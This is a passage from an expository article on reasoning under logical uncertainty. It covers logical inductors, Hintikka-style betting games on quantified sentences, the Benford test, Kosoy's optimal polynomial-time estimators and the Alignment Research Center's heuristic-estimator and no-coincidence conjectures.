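The algorithm is also far too slow to use. If the combined trader dealt in only 20 sentences, and prices were in whole cents, there would be 101²⁰ price lists, or about 10⁴⁰. The algorithm might have to check a large share of them, each against about a million combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which combines the forecasts of all possible programs, giving simpler programs more weight. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical methods in statistics and machine learning also combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

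*Logical Induction* suggests an experiment that uses a narrow subject and only very fast traders, and finds approximate prices by standard numerical methods. It leaves open whether such a system would respect logical patterns well in practice. The general construction doesn't depend on polynomial time, so it also works with traders that have less time, although the resulting market would recognise fewer patterns. It can also be used outside mathematics. For example, if the sentences described the pixels of a webcam image, the market would learn to predict the video.

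The algorithm also can't be directed at a chosen question, so someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture can't make it look for relevant evidence. In the comments on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield objected that one of the most interesting parts of the subject is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. Nate Soares, one of the inventors of logical induction, told another commenter that he hoped the work would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and listed how to choose which computations to run among the open questions.

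### Which rules of plausible inference hold?

Mathematicians often reason by informal rules, such as that a conjecture becomes more likely when one of its consequences turns out to be true. In an example from Corfield, someone is 50% sure of a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, then learns that it gives the right area for a flat ring, the special case of height zero. If they had given a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing this test, their credence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

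A logical inductor obeys a version of this rule in the limit, where supposing that an instance is true never lowers the price of the generalisation. The *conditional price* of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, with a maximum of 1. Let G be a generalisation and I one of its instances. Since G implies I, "G and I" is equivalent to G, and the two have the same limiting price. Dividing that price by the price of I, which is at most 1, can't make it smaller.

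The table shows where this rule and some others hold. The last column covers the nth case on day n, for sequences that a program can list in polynomial time.

| Rule | Limiting prices | nth case on day n, as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem costs a dollar | holds | holds more and more closely |
| If A implies B, then A costs no more than B | holds | holds more and more closely |
| If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices add up to a dollar | holds | holds more and more closely |
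| Supposing an instance true doesn't lower a generalisation's price | holds | holds more and more closely |
| Enough true instances make a generalisation certain | fails for undecidable generalisations | fails for undecidable generalisations |

The last rule is Gaifman's condition in another form. Garrabrant and colleagues had to drop it because no computable method can satisfy it and also be coherent in the limit. For example, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 10ⁿ symbols" approaches a dollar as n grows, but the price of "PA is consistent" converges to less than a dollar.

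Any rule in the table can fail on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 a market prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, because no trader has yet corrected the mistake. The criterion also allows the price of a generalisation to fall on the day the deductive process releases one of its instances. Sometimes the price should fall, because a proof can reveal more than the truth of that instance. If someone found that a huge even number was the sum of two primes in only one way, when thousands were expected, this would confirm Goldbach's conjecture for that number but make a counterexample elsewhere seem more likely.

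It is also hard to predict how a particular proof will change the algorithm's prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". They leave open whether there is a more principled account of how individual inferences should change probabilities.

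Analogy is harder to express as a rule about prices. The mathematician George Pólya proposed that if A is analogous to B, and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. In the comments on Yuan's article, the mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor can detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another of the inventors, answered that in a certain sense it can. If a program can efficiently list two series of hard sentences, and the nth sentences of the two series usually have the same truth value, the prices of these paired sentences will approach each other, except where the market can predict the differences.

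Shulman doubted that many real analogies match sentences one to one in this way. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians' creative leaps repeatedly lead to accurate judgments, some polynomial-time program presumably makes the same leaps. That program could trade in the market, so the prices would eventually be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. The argument applies to every successful method of this kind, including ones nobody can describe. But it doesn't establish which program makes the leaps or how many days that program would need to affect the prices.

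## What settles a bet that no finite check can settle?

In logical induction, a share pays a dollar if its sentence is true, but the market's only outside information about which sentences are true is the list of theorems the deductive process releases. Some sentences never appear on that list, and neither do their negations, so it is unclear whether a price measures how likely a sentence is to be true or only how likely some theory is to prove it.

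### What a finite check can show

Suppose a program can test whether any given number has the property P. If some number has P, checking 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find it, so a finite check can verify "some n has P". If no number has P, the search never ends. "Program X halts" is a claim of this kind, since it means that X stops after some number of steps. One counterexample refutes a claim of the form "every n has P", such as "program X never halts", but no finite number of successful tests can verify it.

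"There are infinitely many primes" means that for every m there is a prime n greater than m. Finding a prime above a million doesn't verify this, because larger values of m remain. Searching above some m without yet finding a prime doesn't refute it either, because the next number might be prime.

| Form | Example | What a finite check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some n has P (Σ₁) | Program X halts | verify it |
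| Every n has P (Π₁) | Program X never halts | refute it |
| For every m there is an n (Π₂) | There are infinitely many primes | neither |
| There is an m such that for every n (Σ₂) | Some program on an infinite list never halts | neither |

Each further switch between "some" and "every" raises the subscript by 1.

The classification depends on how we write the sentence, and a proof may let us write it more simply. Euclid's argument shows that there is always a prime from m + 1 to m! + 1, because any prime factor of m! + 1 is greater than m. With this limit on the search, a single m with no prime in that range would refute the claim that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's argument gives no such limit for pairs of primes that differ by 2.

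*Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a LessWrong post by the computer scientist Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, explains how to bet on whether a program X halts. The buyer of "X halts" receives a dollar when X halts. The buyer of "X never halts" receives a dollar at once and returns it if X halts. Neither arrangement works for the claim about primes.

### What logical induction pays for

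Logical induction settles the claim about primes by proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the claim, and once the deductive process outputs the theorem, a share is worth a dollar in every plausible world.

If A is undecidable, the process never releases A or "not A", so both would be worth nothing in a market that paid only for proofs. But exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so their prices add up to a dollar in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that both limits are above 0. They imagine a trader with one dollar who buys a share of A when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on.

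If the price of A fell towards 0, this trader would buy more and more shares for less than a dollar in total. Because PA never refutes A, there is always a plausible world where each share is worth a dollar, so 1,000 shares would be worth 1,000 dollars there. The trader's possible profits would have no limit, so it would exploit the market. The price of A therefore can't converge to 0, and the same strategy applied to "not A" shows that it can't converge to a dollar.

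Nobody ever collects these profits, and the plausible worlds needn't describe the ordinary natural numbers. Consider a program that searches through all PA proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, but PA can't prove this, so the price of "it halts" converges to a positive amount. The price of "it halts by time t" does converge to 0 for any particular t, just as the price of "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 within a given length" converges to 1.

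Pallavi Sudhir's simple bet does better here, because the buyer of "it never halts" receives a dollar and never has to return it. But a logical inductor can't copy this by pricing every unrefuted Π₁ sentence at a dollar. Its prices for some true Π₂ sentences would then converge to very low values, by Sawin and Demski's theorem in the MIRI report.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove bounds on the price of an undecidable sentence. If the shortest program that prints the sentence has k bits, the sentence's limiting price is at least C/2ᵏ and at most 1 − C/2ᵏ, where C is the same positive constant for every sentence. The bounds for A and "not A" are almost the same, so they don't favour whichever one is true.

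A different theory can reverse the result. If PA is consistent, so is the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA as an axiom. A logical inductor for this theory meets the criterion, but its price for "PA is inconsistent" converges to a dollar. Its prices follow the theorems of the chosen theory, even those that are false of the natural numbers.

### Why no program can calculate the right payout

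One could instead try to base payouts directly on the numbers. Suppose a program computes the colour of any square in an infinite grid of black and white squares. Then "Some row is entirely black" is a Σ₂ sentence. A simple scheme would examine a larger square window of the grid each day, pay a dollar if the window contained a row that is black all the way across, and take the dollar back the next day.

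Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give a counterexample in which a square is black if its row number is at least its column number:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | black | white | white | white |
| Row 2 | black | black | white | white |
| Row 3 | black | black | black | white |

Row 3 is black across the three-by-three window but turns white in column 4. On day t, row t is black all the way across the window, so the scheme pays every day even though no row is entirely black.

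Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that more sophisticated schemes also fail. Suppose a program calculates a payout v(t, A) for each sentence A on each day t, and the payout approaches 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. No program can do this for all Σ₄ sentences or for all Π₄ sentences. Nor can a program calculate rewards for a stated credence p that approach log p if A is true and log(1 − p) if A is false.

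The proof relies on Tarski's theorem. "The payout approaches 1" means that for every margin there is a day after which every payout is within that margin of 1. This is a Π₃ formula, and if the scheme worked, the formula would hold of exactly the true sentences in the class. Tarski's argument shows that no Π₃ formula can do this for all Σ₄ or all Π₄ sentences. The rewards for credences fail for the same reason, because a stated credence of 0.3 would earn a reward approaching log 0.3 if A is true and log 0.7 if A is false.

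A small change to the argument shows that the problem already arises for Π₂ sentences. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "for every m there is a day t > m with v(t, D) < ½".

- If D is true, its payouts approach 1. From some day on they all exceed ½, so D is false.
- If D is false, its payouts approach 0. From some day on they are all below ½, so D is true.

A computable scheme can therefore pay correctly on every Σ₁ and Π₁ sentence, but not on every Π₂ sentence.

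### A game between holder and issuer

Pallavi Sudhir's alternative uses a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka devised to explain quantifiers. Each share has a holder, who bets that the sentence is true, and an issuer, who bets that it is false. The holder chooses a value for x if the sentence begins with "some x", and the issuer chooses if it begins with "every x". They repeat this until no quantifiers are left. A program then checks the remaining claim about particular numbers, and the winner gets a dollar.

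On the grid above, the holder of "some row is entirely black" might choose row 50. The issuer then wins by choosing column 51, where row 50 is white, and can always win by adding 1 to the holder's number. If row 7 were entirely black, the holder could choose it and win whatever column the issuer chose. The order of play matters because an issuer who had to choose column 51 first would lose to a holder who then chose row 51. The daily window fails because it effectively fixes the number of columns before looking for a black row.

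A player may also choose several numbers at once. A holder who chooses rows 10, 50 and 1,000 needs only one of them to be black throughout, though here the issuer still wins with column 1,001. This rule lets some indirect proofs count. For example, the argument about √2 to the power √2 gives two pairs of irrational numbers and shows that, in at least one pair, the first number raised to the power of the second is rational. The holder can submit both pairs without knowing which one works.

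In the forum post's first version, the players choose again every day, and the share is worth a dollar if the holder can keep winning. But if the daily results are a win, a loss, two wins and another loss, the share's value is unclear, and the holder may have to return money already spent. Pallavi Sudhir therefore lets each player choose only once for each quantifier.

### Where the prices go

The traders in this market are programs that also play the game. The market matches a trader who pays 60 cents for A with one who pays 40 cents for "not A", and the winner of their game takes the dollar. A sentence is *constructively true* if some program can win as holder against every other program, and *constructively false* if some program can do so as issuer.

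The main theorem in both versions is that the price of a constructively true sentence tends to a dollar, and the price of a constructively false sentence tends to 0. Suppose the price of a constructively true sentence kept falling below 90 cents. A trader with the winning program could buy it each time and gain at least 10 cents per game, without limit. But those gains would come from the other traders, and the traders have only a finite amount of money between them, so the price can't keep falling below 90 cents.

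This argument assumes that the games end. The rules allow a player to pass while calculating a move, and nothing stops a losing player from passing forever, so the winner may never get paid. The theorem also can't hold as stated if a program calculates the prices. Every Σ₂ sentence is constructively true or constructively false. If some row is entirely black, some program prints its number, even if nobody knows which program. If no row is entirely black, the issuer's program can search each of the holder's rows until it finds a white square. The same is true of Π₂ sentences, with the roles reversed. The theorem would therefore make the prices converge to the truth on all these sentences, which D shows no program can achieve. A deadline for moves would make every game end, but a player whose winning strategy needed a longer search would then lose.

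Some sentences with more quantifiers are neither constructively true nor constructively false. One is "for every program x there is a number y such that x halts within y steps or never halts". PA proves it because if x halts, y can be the number of steps it takes, and otherwise any y works. But a holder's program that could always find y would solve the halting problem, because running x for y steps would show whether x ever halts. The issuer has no winning program either, because a suitable y exists for every x the issuer could choose.

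A logical inductor's price for this sentence tends to a dollar. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that their market's price for every sentence converges, but acknowledge that they don't know the limit in cases like this. The forum post suggests that the limit may depend on the order in which programs join the market. Pallavi Sudhir also has no result about prices before they converge, such as a price of 10 cents for a claim about a remote digit of pi.

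The forum post proposes reading the price as the probability that "we will construct" an x that works for every y we will construct. The price is then lower if a winning move is hard to find, even if the sentence is true. For practical markets, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest selling game-playing programs separately and adding their cost back to the probability estimate.

### Which theory should a reasoner trust?

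Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction takes a theory's theorems as given and doesn't explain why a reasoner should trust that theory. They would like to answer that traders who follow formal theories make money on the market. They suggest measuring a theory's strength by the most a trader could earn by following it.

In logical induction, the limiting price of "some x has P" is never lower than that of any individual case, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh go too far when they also complain that it gives no relation between the two. The relation it lacks is Gaifman's condition, which no computable market can satisfy together with coherence. They concede that their own market doesn't satisfy it either.

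Logical induction allows some choice between theories. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can start with an inductor for pure logic and condition it on the axioms of PA later. An inductor for PA also learns about other theories. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches a dollar, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

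But a consistent theory can still be wrong about numbers, as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" shows. Someone who believed this theory should buy "the search for a contradiction in PA halts", but could win the game only by naming a number of steps within which it halts. If PA is consistent, there is no such number. This supports the view that proof in a chosen theory can't be the final standard of truth. However, the sentence about halting shows that a reasoner who relies on the game alone might never become confident in an elementary theorem.

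For many practical decisions, the two standards agree. An engineer choosing a cipher needs to know whether any program below a certain size can break keys of the length in use within a certain number of steps, not whether the cipher is secure for keys of every length. A finite but enormous check would settle this, and PA proves the correct answer. General claims are still useful as shortcuts. Someone who accepts that n objects have n! possible orders doesn't have to count the orders of 100 objects one by one.

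## How well can truth be estimated on a fixed budget?

An engineer who has to choose a cipher this week can't wait for market prices to converge, so researchers have also studied programs that must give an estimate within a set time. Some extrapolate from similar statements they have had time to check. Others calculate an estimate from the structure of the question.

### The Benford test

The number 3³ is 27, and 3^(3³) is 7,625,597,484,987. The third number in the sequence is 3^(3^(3^…)), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and the fourth is too large to describe conveniently even as a tower.

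All these numbers are powers of 3. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with the digit 1, and the proportion approaches log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, as more powers are included. This is an example of *Benford's law*, a pattern in the first digits of many kinds of numbers. It holds here because 3ᵏ begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread out evenly between 0 and 1.

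Someone with no time to calculate the first digit of the 50th number in the series should therefore give "it begins with a 1" a credence of about 0.301. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turned this into a test for methods that assign probabilities quickly. To pass, a program must give estimates for the nth number that approach 0.301 as n grows, and it must answer within a time limit that depends only on the sentence's place in a fixed list of all sentences. The limit can be generous, but the numbers in the series eventually become too large to calculate within any limit the test allows.

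The test relies on the unproved assumption that the series is an *irreducible pattern* with probability 0.301, an early version of the pseudorandom series in logical induction. This means that no fast program can select a subset in which the proportion of true sentences differs from 0.301 by more than coin tosses would allow. After m selected cases, the permitted difference is proportional to √(log log m / m) and to the length of the selecting program. The test needs this assumption because if, for example, every second number in the series began with a 1, a fast program could exploit this, and 0.301 would be a poor estimate.

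A program that always answers 0.301 passes this test, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version, in which a program's answers must approach the right probability on every irreducible pattern.

The algorithm passes the general version by counting theorems among earlier sentences. This is difficult because each sentence belongs to many groups. If 40% of the sentences with an odd number of symbols are theorems, for example, the algorithm could give a Benford sentence of odd length a probability of either 0.4 or 0.301.

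To choose, the algorithm considers every group Y that contains the sentence and that a short, fast program can recognise. For each candidate probability p and each Y, it looks for another such group X, also containing the sentence, for which the share of theorems among the members common to X and Y is close to p:

- If p is 0.301 and Y is the group with an odd number of symbols, X can be the Benford sentences. About 30.1% of the sentences in both groups are true.
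- If p is 0.4 and Y is the Benford sentences, no short program for X helps. The share in the overlap stays near 30.1%, because the pattern is irreducible.

The penalty for each pair of groups is the larger of two quantities. The first is the length of the program for X. The second is the gap between p and the observed share, multiplied by roughly the square root of the number of cases and divided by the length of the program for Y. For each p, the algorithm finds the lowest penalty that any X gives for each Y, then takes the highest of these over all Y. It returns the p for which this highest penalty is smallest. As the number of cases grows, the highest penalty stays below a fixed bound for 0.301 but grows without limit for 0.4.

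For the Nth sentence, there are about N candidates for each of p, X and Y, and up to N earlier sentences to check. The algorithm may have to run programs about N⁴ times, or 10²⁴ times for the millionth sentence.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular sentence. The first two numbers in the series begin with 2 and 7, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third. In practice, the algorithm would have only two cases to learn from, and neither number begins with 1. The paper also leaves open whether the estimates for undecidable sentences converge, and whether a program that passes can have coherent limits. Nor does a program have to use reasons to pass. The algorithm would arrive at 0.301 by counting cases, even if it were given the argument about logarithms.

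### Estimates that no fast program can beat

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is composite. About one number in 16 of this size is prime, but this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime to about 0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) Betting on prime at these odds is worthwhile because the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. The number is 271 × 28099, so the bet loses.

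One loss doesn't show that 24% was a bad estimate, so Kosoy judges a method by its average performance on many questions. For each size k, a probability distribution gives each question's chance of coming up. An *estimator* receives k and a question, and returns a number in time at most polynomial in k. Its error is the average squared difference between this number and the true answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

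For random numbers of about seven million, always answering 0.063 gives an average error of about 0.059. Answering 0 for multiples of 2, 3 or 5 and 0.24 for the rest reduces the error to about 0.048. An estimator is *optimal* if no other polynomial-time program beats its error by more than a *negligible* amount, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power.

Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality in 2002, so the optimal estimator answers 0 or 1. A better example for computers is *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. Suppose someone picks a random input, publishes the function's output, and asks about a suitably scrambled bit of the input. If one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, no polynomial-time program can guess this bit noticeably better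 than chance. The constant answer ½ is then optimal, with an error of ¼.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions, about 30% of the questions with estimates near 0.3 have the answer yes. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also nearly agree on average.

Conditional estimates can be computed in the usual way, by dividing the estimate for "both are true" by the estimate for the condition. Suppose each puzzle determines two unrelated bits, A and B, that no fast program can guess better than chance. The optimal estimate is ¼ for "both bits are 1" and ½ for "B is 1", so the estimate for "A is 1" given that B is 1 is ¼ ÷ ½ = ½. Another method is to keep only the puzzles in which B is 1 and find an optimal estimator for A among them. Kosoy proves that the two methods agree if the condition isn't too rare.

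The conditional estimate is useful even when the condition is false. If B is 0 in a particular puzzle, "B is 1" contradicts the mathematical facts, just as the wrong parity for the googolth digit of pi does, but the estimate for A given B is still ½. Kosoy proves that any two optimal estimators nearly agree on such puzzles too, as long as estimates for the condition stay far enough above 0. For questions of this kind, a reasoner can therefore suppose something false without making an absurd bet.

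### When optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems, using a looser standard than "negligible". The first allows *advice*, a short extra input that depends on the size k but not on the question. With advice, every problem has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best short program for that size. For some problems, no program can compute the advice.

The second theorem covers problems for which a program can quickly generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For example, it can be hard to tell how many prime factors a large number has, but it is easy to make a number with three by multiplying three primes. The estimator generates many such examples, runs every short program on them, and uses the program with the lowest squared error, which is similar to how machine learning works.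 The estimator needs no advice if the examples can be generated without it.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question of each size, as in the Benford test. A program that always answers 0 and a program that always answers 1 are both fast, and one of them is exactly right on each question. If an estimator keeps answering 0.301, at least one of these programs beats it by a wide margin infinitely often, so it isn't optimal. Only a nearly perfect estimator could be. So 0.301 is a good answer by the Benford test but not by Kosoy's definition.

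Whether 0.1 is an optimal estimate that a digit of pi is a 7 depends on how we group the questions. If the only question of size k is "is digit number 10ᵏ a 7?", 0.1 can't be optimal. If the question of size k is about a random position with k digits, 0.1 is optimal as long as no fast program can do noticeably better. Nothing about the googolth digit itself determines which grouping we should use.

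Kosoy doubts that every sentence has a meaningful probability. One can settle a bet on whether 7614829 is prime within a known time, but a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might stay unsettled indefinitely. Accepting a proof as settlement also requires trusting the theory behind it.

### The presumption of independence

People often estimate the answer to a mathematical question without learning from examples or comparing programs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the rule behind many of these estimates. When nothing is known about how A and B are related, the rule is to multiply their estimated probabilities to get the probability of "A and B". If a connection turns up later, the estimate has to change. The mathematician Terence Tao stated essentially the same rule in 2012.

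For example, about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,200 below a million. The true number is 8,169, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude. The same calculation for x and x + 1 also gives about 5,200, but there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

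### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam had given a heuristic argument for the theorem in 1971.

Suppose a, b and c are all roughly of size N. There are about N³ such triples. For each one, aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is a whole number between about −Nⁿ and 2Nⁿ, so we might expect it to be 0 for about one triple in Nⁿ. That gives about N³/Nⁿ = N^(3−n) solutions near size N. Christiano and colleagues add up a more careful version of this estimate over all sizes to get the probabilities in the table.

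| n | Expected solutions near N = 1,000 | Estimated probability of any solution | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 | 100% | infinitely many |
| 3 | about 1 | 100% | none |
| 4 | about 0.001 | 2.8% | none |
| 5 | about 0.000001 | 0.14% | none |
| 6 or more | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.005% | none |

Further thought changes the estimate for n = 4 in small steps. For example, the estimate includes a chance of about 0.5% that there is a solution with a = 6 and b no larger than 6. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and 2 × 6⁴ is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105 is not a fourth power, since it lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 2.3%.

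Multiplying a solution by 2 or 3 gives another solution, so the chances for different values of a aren't independent. Allowing for this lowers the estimated chance of a solution to 1.4%. Both a⁴ + b⁴ and c⁴ are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Checking more small cases reduces the chance quickly, and after a modest number of checks the estimated probability that there is no solution for any n above 3 is 99.99%.

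The estimate is badly wrong for n = 3. The expected number of solutions rises by about the same amount each time N doubles, so it grows without limit, though very slowly. It is about 1 for numbers up to a hundred, 2 up to ten thousand and 3 up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

The lack of solutions for n = 3 has a better explanation than bad luck. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimate therefore falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this argument centuries before Wiles's proof.

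Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. There are about N⁴ combinations, each with a chance of about 1 in N⁴ of being a solution, so the forecast is again a few, widely spaced solutions. Unlike the forecast for cubes, this one was right. Noam Elkies refuted the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The basic calculation doesn't distinguish between the two equations.

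### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

A proof checker receives a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues would like a similar program for heuristic arguments. Their *heuristic estimator* would receive a quantity and a set of arguments, and always return a best guess. It needs a set because one argument may correct another. They propose six conditions:

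- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 can ensure that its estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- The estimate of a product is the product of the estimates, unless some argument connects the two quantities.

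Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six. A simple candidate is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the arguments leave possible. Suppose A and B can each be 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more. The midpoint rule estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at ½. Exactly one of these products is 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

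Another candidate works through a logic circuit gate by gate, treating each gate's inputs as independent. This is the truth-functional product rule again, so it goes wrong when the inputs are related. In one small circuit from the paper, it estimates the probability that the output is 1 as 30/64 instead of the true 2/8, because two of the gates share an input. A more refined method takes advice as input about which connections to track, but it sometimes returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

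Even an ideal estimator's estimate could become less accurate after it sees a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further from the truth. Someone who selects arguments in order to mislead, like Demski's troll, can usually succeed.

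*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of a certain kind were too low, it should already have raised them.

### Coincidences that need a reason

Heuristic arguments are more trustworthy if their failures have reasons that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for instance, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

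In February 2025 Neyman proposed a formal version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks. The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ exceptions. When n is 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

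Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. Neyman's conjecture is that a polynomial-time program V can check such reasons. Every circuit with the property would have a reasonably short advice string that makes V accept, while 99% of random circuits would have none.

If V could never accept a circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this equality, which would mean that whenever no input satisfies a condition, there is a short proof that none does. Neyman's version allows V some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Whether an input ending in n zeros is an exception then depends only on its middle n bits. These have 2ⁿ possible values, each with about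 a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing exceptions, so the chance of having none is about 37%. Some circuits of this form have the property without any further structure, so V has to accept the form itself as sufficient reason, even though it will often be wrong.

The principle requires an explanation only for coincidences that occur much more often than chance predicts. Jacob Hilton, also at the centre, points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

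The conjecture appears to be open. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In a comment, Neyman reported that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with the property had very obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves a stronger form under an extra assumption. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose random neural networks as an alternative to reversible circuits and prove conditions under which the networks' outputs are nearly independent.

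### Competing with random sampling

One can also estimate an average by trying random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that deductive methods can always do at least as well. Roughly, the conjecture is that every program has a short explanation of its structure from which an estimator can match the accuracy of sampling in the same time. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, the estimator must match sampling on average over many randomly chosen questions about the program. The conjecture isn't fully precise, because it requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term that has no formal definition.

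A mechanistic estimator must not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of scoring each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a program checks 100 numbers below 2³⁰ and finds sixty +1s and forty −1s. Sampling estimates the average score of all the numbers below 2³⁰ at 20/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from an average of 0 and changes only the 100 terms it has checked, which gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

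The assumption behind this second estimate now has strong support. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total score up to N grows more slowly than any power of N with exponent above 1/2, much as a sum of coin tosses would. Alpöge's machine-checked proof of the hypothesis therefore confirms that the scores nearly cancel, but not that they are independent in every other respect.

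In May 2026 the centre's researchers proved that deduction can beat sampling for one class of neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that pass numbers through a fixed number of layers, each containing n units. The connections between units have random strengths, called weights. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs.

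The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, correlations and higher-order departures from a bell curve. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², while this method needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial function and that ε² is at most about 1/n². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units of a more common type, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

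Random networks are the easiest case for the presumption of independence, because they have little structure to overlook. Training creates structure, and the *Mike's-Eye View* concedes that the centre doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. It also calls continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag".

### Support that a later argument can remove

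The three approaches use different information, so they also fail in different ways.

| | Benford algorithm | Optimal polynomial-time estimator | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a sentence and a time limit | a question from a known distribution, sometimes with advice | a quantity and a set of arguments |
| Promise | the right frequency in the limit, for irreducible patterns | an average error that no fast rival noticeably beats | a best guess that responds sensibly to arguments |
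| Main weakness | no guarantee for any one sentence | may not exist, and depends on how one groups the questions | misses connections that nobody has pointed out |

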